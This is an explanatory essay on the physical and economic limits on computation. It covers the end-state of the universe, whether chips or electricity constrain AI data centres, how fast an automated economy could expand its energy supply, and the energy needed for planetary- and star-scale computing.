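If w stayed constant at a value below −1, the density of dark energy would rise without limit, and the expansion rate would become infinite in a finite time. With a w of −1.1, this would happen in roughly 100 billion years. Cosmologists call it the Big Rip because the expansion would tear apart galaxies, planets, atoms and atomic nuclei.

The horizon would shrink as the end approached, and its temperature would rise in inverse proportion to the time left. As in a collapsing universe, a being would need infinite energy to have infinite subjective time before the end, but it could reach only a finite and shrinking amount of matter, so the total computation would be finite.

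Current observations give little reason to expect a Big Rip. The histories that best fit DESI's data have w below −1 in the past but above it today, so dark energy is now getting weaker.

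## Whether chips or electricity limit AI data centres today

Dark energy may determine how much computation is possible over trillions of years, but a company planning its next AI data centre is more likely to run short of chips or electricity. Altman expects electricity to be the lasting limit. In May 2025 he told a US Senate committee that robots would eventually make chips and network equipment more and more cheaply, so the cost of AI "will converge to the cost of energy". *Transcript* (Lima-Strong, 2025) also records his prediction that the abundance of energy would limit the abundance of AI.

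Altman made the prediction while answering a senator's question about federal policy. It isn't in his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (Altman, 2025), which lists energy alongside chips, training data and supercomputers as things that growing demand for AI requires. Altman told the senators that he also works with Helion, a company developing fusion power, so he isn't a neutral witness.

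His claim is about both cost and quantity, and it could be right about only one of them. Electricity might be a small part of a data centre's costs even when the owner can't get enough of it.

### What a one-gigawatt site costs

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, has modelled the yearly cost of a typical US data centre whose computers can draw one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The total is $8.5 billion a year. The model assumes that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, that the computers draw 71% of their maximum power on average, and that cooling and other overheads add 14%. The yearly electricity bill is therefore

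1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 ≈ $590 million,

which is 7% of the total.

Most of the rest pays for hardware. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) estimates that a gigawatt of servers costs $30 billion, and that the building, cooling, electrical equipment and land cost another $14 billion. Because servers wear out or become obsolete much sooner than buildings, Epoch's cost model charges 24% of the servers' price to each year, but only 13% of the building's. Both percentages include a return on the money invested.

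| | Price to build | Cost per year | Share of yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $30 billion | $7.2 billion | 75% |
| Building, cooling, electrical equipment and land | $14 billion | $1.8 billion | 19% |
| Electricity | | $0.6 billion | 6% |

This adds up to more than $8.5 billion because Epoch's two estimates use different prices, but the share for electricity is almost the same.

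If electricity doubled in price, computation at this site would cost about 7% more. If a chip draws one kilowatt, or 2.5 kilowatts including its share of servers, networking and cooling (the ratio Epoch AI uses), the cost of running it for an hour would rise from about $3.00 to $3.21.

Other assumptions change electricity's share of the cost but don't make it the main cost. If the servers lasted three years, the yearly total would be about $13 billion and electricity would be less than 5% of it. If they lasted seven, electricity would be about 8%. The investment firm Bernstein assumes a much higher electricity price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, which gives a yearly bill of $1.3 billion according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. With Epoch's other costs unchanged, that would be 14% of the total.

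For Altman's prediction to come true, hardware and buildings would have to become far cheaper. At Epoch's electricity price, the other costs would have to fall about 13-fold before electricity made up half the total, and about 120-fold before it made up 90%.

The first of these falls is more plausible than it sounds, because chips sell for much more than they cost to manufacture. Bernstein estimates that chip factories and memory makers each receive only $1 billion to $1.2 billion per gigawatt. Together, that is about half a billion dollars a year over the life of the servers, slightly less than the electricity costs. If competition or automation pushed the price of hardware close to these manufacturing costs, electricity would become a major expense. But robots that made chips cheaply could probably also make power plants cheaply, which would lower the cost of electricity.

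### The price of power and the wait for it

An operator that has servers but no electricity loses far more than the cost of the electricity. A gigawatt of servers costs $7.2 billion a year, so leaving them idle for a month costs about $600 million, roughly the cost of powering them for a year. Operators will therefore pay a high price to get electricity sooner.

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) argues that the United States has enough electricity for its data centres but can't connect them to the grid quickly. Before a grid operator connects a new power plant or data centre, it simulates the effect on the grid at times of peak demand and works out which lines and substations need upgrading. The typical power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Data centres join a separate but similar queue. In October 2025, requests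 to connect data centres to the main Texas grid totalled 143.5 gigawatts, while the grid's record demand was 85.9 gigawatts.

These queues overstate how much anyone will build. Developers often apply in several places for the same project, or before they have customers, and since 2000 they have withdrawn 72% of their requests. Withdrawals lengthen the delay, because the operator may have to repeat its studies of the projects further back in the queue. Works in Progress recommends auctioning places in a faster queue, so that the most valuable projects would connect first.

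Some operators generate their own electricity. When xAI's data centre in Memphis opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid, so the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, calculates that a site running on its own gas power needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand to keep the supply reliable. Generating power this way is expensive, but even if it doubled the price of electricity, the extra cost over a year would be about the same as the cost of leaving the servers idle for one month.

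Turbines are now scarce too. Orders rose 70% in 2025, and the IEA doubts that on-site gas is necessarily faster for large data centres. Satellite images show that land clearing or construction has started at only about a fifth of the planned US projects.

Transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, are another cause of delay. *Power Is the First AI Policy*, from New York University's Development Research Institute, reports that transformer delivery used to take 24 to 30 months and now takes four or five years. It also reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of US data-centre capacity planned for 2026 faced delay or cancellation.

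Technology executives have been complaining about power for years. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, has said that power will limit every future data centre, and Mark Zuckerberg has said that Meta would build bigger clusters if it could get the energy. At the same Senate hearing as Altman, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave said that the spare capacity in existing infrastructure would soon be gone. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, blamed permits more than generation. He said Microsoft could usually get local and state permits in six to nine months, but a federal wetlands permit took 18 to 24.

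The most recent reports reach similar conclusions. Arshad's *A 'mismatch in timing'* (2026) cites the insurance broker Howden's finding that data centres' demand for power is growing by 19% a year while the grid grows by 2%. Public opposition has become another obstacle. Wilden's *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (2026) reports an estimate by the energy analysts Orennia that 191 gigawatts of planned capacity faced new risk after the US midterm elections in November. Martucci's *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (2026) also lists shortages of skilled workers as an obstacle.

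Grids have spare power most of the time because their owners build them to meet peak demand, which lasts only a few hours a year. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, describes an estimate that the US grid could handle 76 gigawatts of extra demand if data centres cut their yearly energy use by 0.25%, all of it at peak times. That is equivalent to shutting down for 22 hours a year. Ostrovsky points out that operators would already be doing this if it were easy. AI computers need high, sustained power, especially during training. The IEA notes that their demand can also swing by more than half of the site's capacity within a second, though batteries can smooth these swings.

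### Shortages of chips and memory

An AI chip combines a processor, which only a few factories can make, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A process called advanced packaging joins them closely enough to exchange data at high speed. A shortage of processors, memory or packaging capacity delays the finished chip.

Memory is the clearest shortage. The IEA reports that high-bandwidth memory became scarce within about six months and expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* still described demand for AI chips as greater than supply. This suggests that power is not the only limit on data centres, because unsold chips should be piling up if it were.

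Even so, chip production is growing very quickly. Epoch estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes for Google, 65% more than in the previous quarter. Because the newer chips are also more powerful, their total computing capacity doubled to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip from 2022. By late 2025, chip companies had delivered the equivalent of about 15 million H100s in all.

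Epoch also estimates that AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. It calculated this from the number of chips sold and the power each would need, so the figure would include any chips sitting in warehouses and is not evidence that operators found power for all their chips.

In China, chips are the more obvious limit. US export controls restrict the technology that Huawei, China's largest AI chip designer, can use. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. At the Senate hearing, Senator Ted Budd said that China would not fail to build the energy supply it needed for the most advanced models. But more power plants wouldn't help a company much if it couldn't get the chips to use the electricity.

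### Which constraint is binding

Experts disagree about how much electricity limits AI data centres. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, an earlier Epoch analysis, expected power to be the first limit on training and chip manufacturing the second. *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity the tightest constraint on US computing capacity. But Epoch AI's *AI energy use* records that by December 2025, Ho and colleagues at Epoch were arguing that power was less of a bottleneck than people thought. Ostrovsky reasons that energy is cheap compared with hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford to power them.

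That reasoning works well for the price of power but less well for the delay, because companies can't get a transformer that hasn't been made yet, however much they pay. Still, the delays have not stopped growth. Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months. Among the large sites that Epoch tracked in 2025, the expected time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from one year to 3.6 years.

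Whether chips or electricity is the tighter limit depends on whose output one wants to raise. A US company with servers waiting for a grid connection would gain most from more power. Worldwide, the number of working chips limits total output however much electricity is available, and the memory shortage will keep that number low until at least the end of 2027. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that supplies of turbines, transformers and advanced chips all tightened over the same year. One would expect this when companies order chips and power together, since a company facing a delay in one has less reason to hurry the other.

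Money could also become the limit. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that in June 2026, capital spending by five of the largest technology companies was on course to exceed their operating cash flow within months. But an Epoch case study of Anthropic concluded in August that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The IEA expects the pace of construction to depend on whether investors continue to believe that AI will be profitable.

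Operators in these disputes lack equipment, permits and connections in the right places at the right time, but there is no physical shortage of energy. The IEA expects all the world's data centres, including those that don't run AI, to use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity.

### Data centres in orbit

Works in Progress mentions that Google is exploring a data centre in space powered by solar panels. It would not need a grid operator to approve a connection, and in a suitable orbit its panels would be in sunlight almost all the time.

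Putting a data centre in orbit would save little on electricity. A gigawatt site on Earth spends about $3 billion on electricity in five years. If the orbital version weighed 10,000 tonnes, or 10 kilograms per kilowatt, launching it would have to cost less than $300 a kilogram for the electricity savings to cover the launch. It would need about three square kilometres of solar panels at 25% efficiency. It would also need more than a square kilometre of radiator, giving off heat from both faces at 300 kelvin, because there is no air or water to carry the heat away.

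The stronger attraction of orbital data centres is speed. If a company could launch one a year before the grid could connect an equivalent on the ground, it would avoid about $7 billion in idle servers. But this works only if rockets, solar panels and radiators are easier to get than turbines and transformers. An orbital data centre also needs just as much memory as one on the ground.

### How fast AI is getting cheaper

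Better information technology has changed the cost of AI much more than any likely change in electricity prices could. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, Epoch AI, September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, about ten days of progress would make up for a doubling in the price of electricity.

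Other estimates are lower. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that prices fall five- to tenfold a year, and Altman put the fall at about tenfold in written testimony. The rate depends heavily on the test. *The Price of Progress* cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold on another.

More efficient chips account for only a small part of this. Epoch estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by about 40% a year. Its records for the largest sites show a similar improvement. Computing capacity at these sites doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3-fold a year, while power capacity grows 2.3-fold, so each watt does about 43% more computing every year.

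If chips contribute a factor of 1.4 to a 13-fold fall in cost, everything else must contribute a factor of about nine. This includes smaller models that match the scores of older, larger ones, and software that uses the chips more fully. Some of it may be lower profit margins, which save no energy. But the IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has also fallen at least tenfold a year, so most of the fall in price seems to reflect energy savings.

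These savings are essential if, as Altman's testimony says, a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Each equal step in intelligence would then take, say, ten times the resources of the last. Without any gain in efficiency, an industry that started at 30 gigawatts and took one such step a year would need all the world's electricity in little more than two years. If the cost of a given capability fell tenfold a year, the industry could take the same steps while staying at 30 gigawatts. On Altman's figures, progress in AI depends at least as much on information technology as on energy.

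### Whether efficiency saves energy

Total energy use has risen despite these savings. The IEA reports that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. If the energy per task fell tenfold over the same period, these centres did about 15 times as much work, measured in tasks of a fixed kind. Major AI companies reported three times as many active users, so on these figures the work per user grew about fivefold.

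When a machine needs less energy for a job, the job becomes cheaper and people do more of it, which economists call a rebound effect. In 1865 William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal by making steam power worth using in many more places. Total energy use rises only if demand grows by a larger factor than efficiency does.

Most of the new demand in AI comes from new kinds of work. The IEA calculates that if a simple AI query replaced every conventional internet search, those queries would use less than 4 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, under 1% of what data centres already use. But generating video, reasoning at length or working as an agent can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. These uses were too expensive before efficiency improved.

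Altman testified that lower prices lead to much more use, and CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* makes a similar argument from the events of early 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown that an advanced model could be much cheaper to develop, yet OpenAI and its partners announced their $500 billion Stargate programme at about the same time.

This doesn't prove that efficiency caused all the growth, because models also became more capable and companies would have built some of the new data centres anyway in the hope of future profits. Measuring the rebound properly would require an estimate of how much electricity AI would have used if efficiency had not improved. AI might have used more electricity per task but far less in total, because few people would have paid for the tasks.

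As long as power is what limits data centres, more efficient chips are unlikely to reduce total power use, because an operator with customers waiting will use the spare power to run more chips. Total use would fall only if customers already had as much AI as they wanted, or if chips were too scarce for operators to use all the power they had saved.

Sasha Luccioni, who studies the environmental effects of AI, objects to treating the growth in demand as inevitable. *AI Doesn't Need More Energy* (Luccioni, 2025), a reply to Altman's Senate appearance, attributes that growth to Silicon Valley's pursuit of artificial general intelligence through ever larger models. This is a fair criticism of Altman's prediction, which assumes that people will always want as much AI as the energy supply allows, although customers have so far behaved as he expected.

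Forecasts differ on how much data centres' electricity use will grow. The IEA expects it to double between 2025 and 2030, from 485 terawatt-hours to 950, and expects use at AI-focused sites to triple. Ostrovsky calculates that if present trends continued, AI data centres in the United States could demand 100 gigawatts by the end of the decade. At 71% of full power, they would use about 620 terawatt-hours a year, two-thirds of the IEA's 2030 total for all data centres worldwide. The IEA forecasts less growth mainly because it expects the bottlenecks to continue. It thinks growth after 2030 could be faster than its main projection if investment removes them.

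### Stiefel and Coggan's argument against superintelligence

The neuroscientists Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argued in *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* that energy would probably prevent superintelligence altogether. They reasoned that a machine more intelligent than people would use energy far less efficiently than a brain does. It would also have to outdo a large population, not just one person, because human societies advance through many people working together. They concluded that it would probably need orders of magnitude more energy than a highly industrialised country has.

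In outline, the estimate is a multiplication:

power needed = power of one brain × inefficiency of the machine × number of people to outdo

A human brain runs on about 20 watts. Suppose a machine is 10,000 times less efficient and has to outdo ten million people. It would need two trillion watts, about four times the average electricity use of the United States.

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the inefficiency factor staying large. This factor describes how much energy a computer of the time would need to do what a brain does. But a computer can get the same result without working the way a brain does, and today's chips still use far more energy than the physical minimum for erasing information. If the energy per task falls tenfold a year, a 10,000-fold disadvantage disappears in four years.

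By 2026 the factor was already small for many tasks. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model. A 20-watt brain uses that much in 1.8 minutes, so the chatbot uses less energy than the brain of anyone who would take longer to write the same answer. An agent that used a thousand times as much energy would use as much as a brain does in 30 hours, or nearly four eight-hour working days. Some of the software that agents now write would take a programmer about that long.

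The second multiplier is also weaker than it looks. Each person has to learn separately, over decades, while a company trains a model once and runs as many copies as its chips allow. The final training run of xAI's Grok 4 used as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year, which is little per person when spread over millions of users. Every copy still needs power to run, but Li and Bye of Epoch AI argued in October 2026 that the data centres companies were already building could support more AI agents than the United States has workers.

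Those agents do not yet match human workers. In November 2026, Epoch tested six leading models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees. Human brains also still use little power. The 30 gigawatts that AI data centres could draw at the end of 2025 would run about 1.5 billion brains.

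## How fast an automated economy could expand its energy supply

Data-centre operators are waiting for turbines, transformers and memory chips, and manufacturers need more factories and skilled workers to catch up. If AI and robots did all the work, factories could make the workers too. Growth would then depend on how quickly machines, factories and power stations could together build more of themselves.

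In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series published on the forum LessWrong in 2026, Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast an automated economy could expand its energy supply. The first part assumes that AI and robots can replace people throughout production but technology doesn't otherwise improve. Even so, Binder finds that the economy could double about once a year.

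### Machines that build more machines

An extra factory has little value today without workers to staff it. Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. An economy that could manufacture its own workers could put far more of its output into growth.

Suppose a group of automated factories worth $1 billion produces $1 billion of goods a year. It uses $400 million of those goods as materials and another $100 million to replace worn-out machines. The remaining $500 million can go into new factories, so the group grows at a rate of 0.5 a year. If it reinvests continuously, it doubles in 0.69/0.5, or about 1.4 years.

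A real economy has hundreds of industries that depend on one another. The US government publishes input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Binder combined the 2017 tables for 398 industries with data on how much equipment each one needs and how fast it wears out, and then looked for the highest rate, g, at which all of them could grow together:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

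Here x is a list of every industry's output. Ax is the part that industries use up as materials, such as the steel in a car. Dx replaces worn-out equipment and buildings, and gBx provides the new ones needed for growth. Nothing is left for people to consume. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the highest possible growth rate, g. In the mix of industries that achieves it, construction and machinery make up 37% of output, compared with 6% today.

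In each row of the table, Binder adds more costs to those above, and the doubling time lengthens. On a wartime schedule, factories run day and night but stop for maintenance.

| Assumption added | Doubling time on a wartime schedule (months) | Doubling time with no stops at all (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 | 6 |
| Robots and computers replace workers | 11 | 7 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much equipment | 12 | 7 |
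| New buildings take six months to come into use, and equipment one month | 14 | 9 |
| People consume part of the output | 26 | 15 |

Replacing workers adds little because robots and data centres would make up only about 2% of output. A $30,000 robot that worked around the clock and replaced labour costing $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. If robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time in the second row would rise from 11 months to 18.

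Binder assumes that matching a human brain takes about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but the estimate behind this figure has a range of four orders of magnitude. If the true number were a hundred times higher, the cost of computing would slow growth much more, at least until AI became cheaper to run.

### Starting from today's economy

These doubling times apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The second part of the series covers how long it would take to reach that mix without reducing anyone's current consumption. Output of machinery and metals could double within months, because the United States makes far less of both than rapid growth would require. Electricity and other utilities would be the slowest of the important industries to grow, because they are already large and need a lot of equipment to expand.

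If the economy reinvested half its output and new equipment took six months to come into use, energy output would double in 4.3 years and double again in another 2.3. Reinvesting more than about 70% would barely help, because the industries that make machinery couldn't expand any faster. Tearing down offices and shops for materials would save a few months at most.

### Why energy is the slowest industry to reproduce

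The energy payback time of a power source is how long it must run to return the energy used to build it. A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produced 10 megajoules a day would have a payback time of ten days. An economy that depended on such panels could not grow at a rate of more than 0.1 a day, even if nothing else required energy.

Binder calculated a similar payback time for every industry, measured as the days of its own output needed, directly or through its suppliers, to build a copy of it. With today's technology, the payback time is about 40 days for oil and gas extraction, 30 for electricity generation, 29 for machine-tool factories, 18 for steelmaking and 10 for computing. Energy therefore limits growth more than any other industry, and far more than computing does.

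If energy were free, the economy's doubling time would fall only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. These figures exclude offices and other things that only human workers need.

The payback times of 30 and 40 days seem to conflict with published studies, which Binder summarises as showing about a year for present-day energy sources. This is partly because the input-output method counts each kind of energy separately, so the figure for electricity leaves out the coal that a steelworks burns directly. If solar electricity replaced all fossil fuels, one industry would have to supply every factory's energy, and that industry's payback time would be 1.6 years. The whole economy would then take about 17 months to double, so energy would be by far the most important limit on its growth.

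Binder's earlier calculation, which keeps the offices, shows how much the choice of energy source matters.

| Energy source | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|
| Today's fossil-fuel economy | 11 |
| The same, if oil and gas needed five times as much equipment | 14 |
| Nuclear power at projected 2030 costs | 17 |
| Solar power with four hours of battery storage, at projected 2030 costs | 18 |

Fossil fuels allow the fastest growth but can't sustain it for long. People have already extracted about half of all recoverable oil, and building an economy four times as large would use up most of the rest. Natural gas would last for several more doublings and coal for longer, but burning so much of either would be disastrous for the climate. The solar figure is too optimistic because four hours of storage won't last the night, as Binder agreed when a reader pointed this out.

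### Doubling with and without a construction delay

If power sources take one year to produce as much energy as was used to build them, a simple estimate is that energy supply could grow at a continuously compounded rate of 100% a year, doubling in 0.69 years, or just over eight months. This assumes that all the energy goes into building more power sources and that they start working at once.

Now suppose that each new power source takes half a year to build, and that builders must commit the energy for it at the start. The sources that open today depend on the energy supply of six months ago, which was smaller. With a payback time T and a delay L, the growth rate g must satisfy

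g = (1/T) × e^(−gL).

For T = 1 year and L = ½ year, g is 0.70 a year. At that rate, the supply six months ago was 70% of today's, so growth is 70% as fast as it would be without the delay. The doubling time is 0.99 years.

This is still optimistic, because it assumes all the energy goes to building power sources. If half went to running computers or heating homes, the doubling time would be about 20 months.

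### When waste heat would rival sunlight

Humanity uses energy at an average rate of about 20 terawatts, nearly all of which ends up as heat. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. Energy use would have to double between 12 and 13 times for waste heat to equal absorbed sunlight. Energy use has recently grown by roughly 2% a year, and at that rate the doublings would take more than 400 years. At one doubling a year, they would take less than 13 years, plus about four more to account for slower growth at the start.

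The Earth would then have to radiate twice as much heat as it does now. Because radiation rises as the fourth power of temperature, the planet would become about 19% hotter on the absolute scale, an increase of almost 50°C. Serious warming would start much sooner. After six doublings, waste heat would be about 1% of absorbed sunlight, or 2.5 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface. That is about two-thirds of the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air.

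This limit applies to nuclear power, fossil fuels and solar power beamed down from space, all of which add heat. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that the Earth would have absorbed anyway, though dark panels on snow or pale desert would warm it. They are limited by the available surface. At an average of 40 watts per square metre, panels covering all the world's land would produce about 6,000 terawatts, which is 300 times today's energy use, or a little more than eight doublings. Floating panels at sea could add a few times as much. Under either limit, exponential growth on Earth would end within a few decades unless it was much slower than one doubling a year, and any further growth would have to happen in space.

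### Robots that double in about a year

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) reached a similar doubling time by simpler methods. They expect growth to begin before robots can do all physical work, with AI telling human workers exactly what to do. They estimate that workers could become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers could double as AI takes over office jobs. Together, these changes would increase physical output about tenfold.

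Fully automated factories would come next. One way to estimate how fast they could grow is to calculate how long factories take to produce goods worth as much as their own buildings and equipment. US manufacturing produced about half that value in 2022, so it would take about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think better management by AI could cut this to a year or less.

They also estimated how long a humanoid robot would take to earn the cost of building another. Their initial estimate was about five months. They raised it to one to two years to allow for other constraints, then lowered it to about a year because AI would make the robots cheaper to build.

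This is weaker confirmation of Binder's result than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar describe their work as a rough research note and credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method. Binder's input-output model is more detailed, because it includes the mines, steelworks and power stations that supply the factories.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. They estimate from the record of other industries that the cost of a robot would halve after one to five doublings of the number of robots, which would double the growth rate. They mention that rats can double their numbers in about six weeks and fruit flies in days as evidence of how fast machines might eventually reproduce, though animals don't have to build power lines or chip factories.

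### Why many economists expect much slower growth

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. Binder cites Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would add about 1% to US economic output over ten years, but objects that Acemoglu in effect assumed AI would stay at its 2023 abilities. Acemoglu also estimated gross domestic product (GDP), which depends on prices, while Binder counts physical output. If robots made steel and cars extremely cheap, physical output could grow enormously while GDP grew much less.

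A more general objection is that tasks depend on one another, so the ones machines still can't do limit output. If a factory needs a human inspector to approve every product, ten times as many robots won't produce ten times as many approved products. Binder replies that automation would free workers for the remaining tasks. If people had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, and engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by then.

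Twentyfold growth is just over four doublings, whereas the limit from waste heat would allow about 12. Under the reply, engineers would therefore have roughly a decade to automate the remaining tasks. The reply also assumes that workers such as accountants and drivers could learn to do whatever robots couldn't.

It's also unclear who would buy so many goods. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. The argument for growth beyond that relies on competition, because a country that reinvested less than its rivals would soon fall behind them in industrial and military power. Binder applies the same reasoning to regulation, arguing that a ban on robots would have to cover every country because any country that allowed them would quickly become much richer. But this assumes that governments couldn't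 enforce an agreement, and the input-output tables can't show whether they could.

Delays in producing chips are another possible obstacle. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that chip production probably has the longest delay of the feedback loops through which AI could improve itself. A reader of Binder's series argued that chip factories might be too complex to expand quickly, however much money companies spent. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for long delays by building more factories at once. But Binder hadn't examined the problem in detail, and accepted that grouping chips with other products in the tables might hide a bottleneck.

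A commenter who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, thought Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave little indication of how likely it was. This is fair, because Binder's calculation assumes full automation, and *The AI Industrial Explosion* acknowledges that economists who expect slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen. But if machines do become able to do all industrial work, those economists would need another reason to expect growth of only a few per cent.

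### How better designs could shorten the payback time

Existing production methods suit an economy in which labour is expensive and machines last for decades. The third part of the series calculates that changing them could reduce the doubling time to between four and eight months without any new technology. An automated economy wouldn't need offices, and it could use cheaper machines that wore out sooner. It could also return to some older methods. A 1947 steel mill employed more workers than a modern one but needed less equipment per tonne of steel, which would be an advantage if robots made labour cheap.

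New designs could expand the energy supply much faster. Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, mainly because they contain enough glass and metal to survive outdoors for 25 years. Binder designed a thin plastic solar film that would roll out across the ground and last for one year. A square metre would take about 4.1 megajoules to make and generate an average of 40 watts, so it would produce as much energy as was used to make it in 28 hours.

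A power system also needs cables, converters and storage. With iron-air batteries for the night and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the payback time would rise to about ten days. After adding the energy and time needed to build the factories, Binder estimates that the system could double in 16 days. With factories like today's, it would take about a month.

If panel area doubled every 16 days, it could in theory cover all the world's land in less than five months, but shortages of materials and long supply chains would probably slow this down. Known reserves of caesium and iodine, which the film uses, would run out at about 100 terawatts, although iodine is also available from seawater and other designs might not need caesium. Robots and chips have longer supply chains than solar film, and Binder thinks they could limit growth more.

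The design also depends on parts that don't yet work well enough. Engineers have tested one of the battery's catalysts for only hundreds of hours, but it would have to last a year. Binder calculates how quickly a finished design could reproduce, but not how long AI would take to finish it.

Some forecasters expect a Dyson sphere, a vast collection of solar panels around the Sun, within a few years of AI taking over AI research. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that researchers have thought hard about how capable AI might become, but rarely about how difficult projects like this would be. Epoch AI could find only one public example of research on that difficulty, Binder's work on energy.

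Epoch AI wants researchers to choose a specific technology, state how many AI workers there would be and what they could do, and then estimate how long the project would take. It argues that an estimate for a billion AIs as good as human experts would be useful even if nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent. If those AIs could complete a project in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. A project they couldn't complete might still be possible for smarter AIs.

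Better information technology can't do much about the energy needed to make a kilogram of metal. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum that thermodynamics allows. Better designs save energy mainly by using fewer kilograms, as the solar film does. They can also make factories quicker to build, which matters more and more as the payback time shrinks. The growth formula gives these doubling times:

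| Energy payback time | No construction delay | Two-week delay | Half-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 253 days | 263 days | 360 days |
| 36 days | 25 days | 33 days | 95 days |
| 10 days | 7 days | 14 days | 59 days |

If construction still took half a year, cutting the payback time from a year to ten days would make energy supply double only about six times as fast. If AI also cut construction to two weeks, supply would double about 26 times as fast as in the original example.

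## Computers on the scale of a star and beyond

An economy that doubled every year would run out of room on Earth within a few decades, but it could keep growing in space. How much computing it could do there depends on how much power its computers use and how many operations they get from each joule:

operations per second = power (watts) × efficiency (operations per joule)

Computing speed is efficiency multiplied by power, so its growth rate is the sum of theirs. In the blog post *Bit operations*, the astronomer Gregory Laughlin examined rankings of the world's fastest supercomputers. Over twenty years, the combined speed of the top ten rose nearly 10,000-fold while efficiency rose about 1,000-fold, so the machines' power use must have risen almost tenfold. Speed therefore grew at a continuously compounded rate of about 46% a year, with efficiency contributing 35 percentage points and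 power 11.

Efficiency can't keep supplying most of the growth. A computer that erases information can't do better than Landauer's limit, which at 300 kelvin is 3.5×10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. Laughlin expects supercomputers to reach it in about fifty years, while the futurist Anders Sandberg gives 2048 in *Energy requirements of the singularity*. The date depends partly on how many bits each operation is assumed to erase. If efficiency kept improving by 40% a year, chips like Nvidia's B200 would reach the limit in 35 years assuming 1,000 erasures per operation, or in 56 assuming one. After that, a computer that erases information could compute faster only by using more power or running colder.

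### From the Earth's sunlight to other stars

Laughlin and the astrophysicist Fred Adams, with two colleagues, estimated when computing would outgrow the Earth's energy supply. Centauri Dreams' *Cloud Computing at Astronomical Scales* (2021) reports that computers were then using about two ten-millionths of the 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight that reach the Earth's surface. If computing kept growing exponentially, it would need all of that sunlight in about a century. Laughlin and Adams concluded that lack of energy might prevent AI from becoming superhuman and transforming civilisation unless it did so before then.

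A century is about right if data centres' electricity use keeps doubling every five years, the rate the IEA expects until 2030. But AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. At that rate, the 30 gigawatts of AI capacity at the end of 2025 would become 10¹⁷ watts in 37 years. Laughlin's later blog post, *reversible*, puts the date "within decades". Waste heat would warm the planet well before then, so *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) suggests moving data centres into space.

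Neither date would limit superintelligence much. Laughlin and Adams calculated that computers could become more than 10⁷ times as efficient. Combined with five million times as much power, that would let the Earth support about 5×10¹³ times as much computing as in 2021 before it ran out of sunlight.

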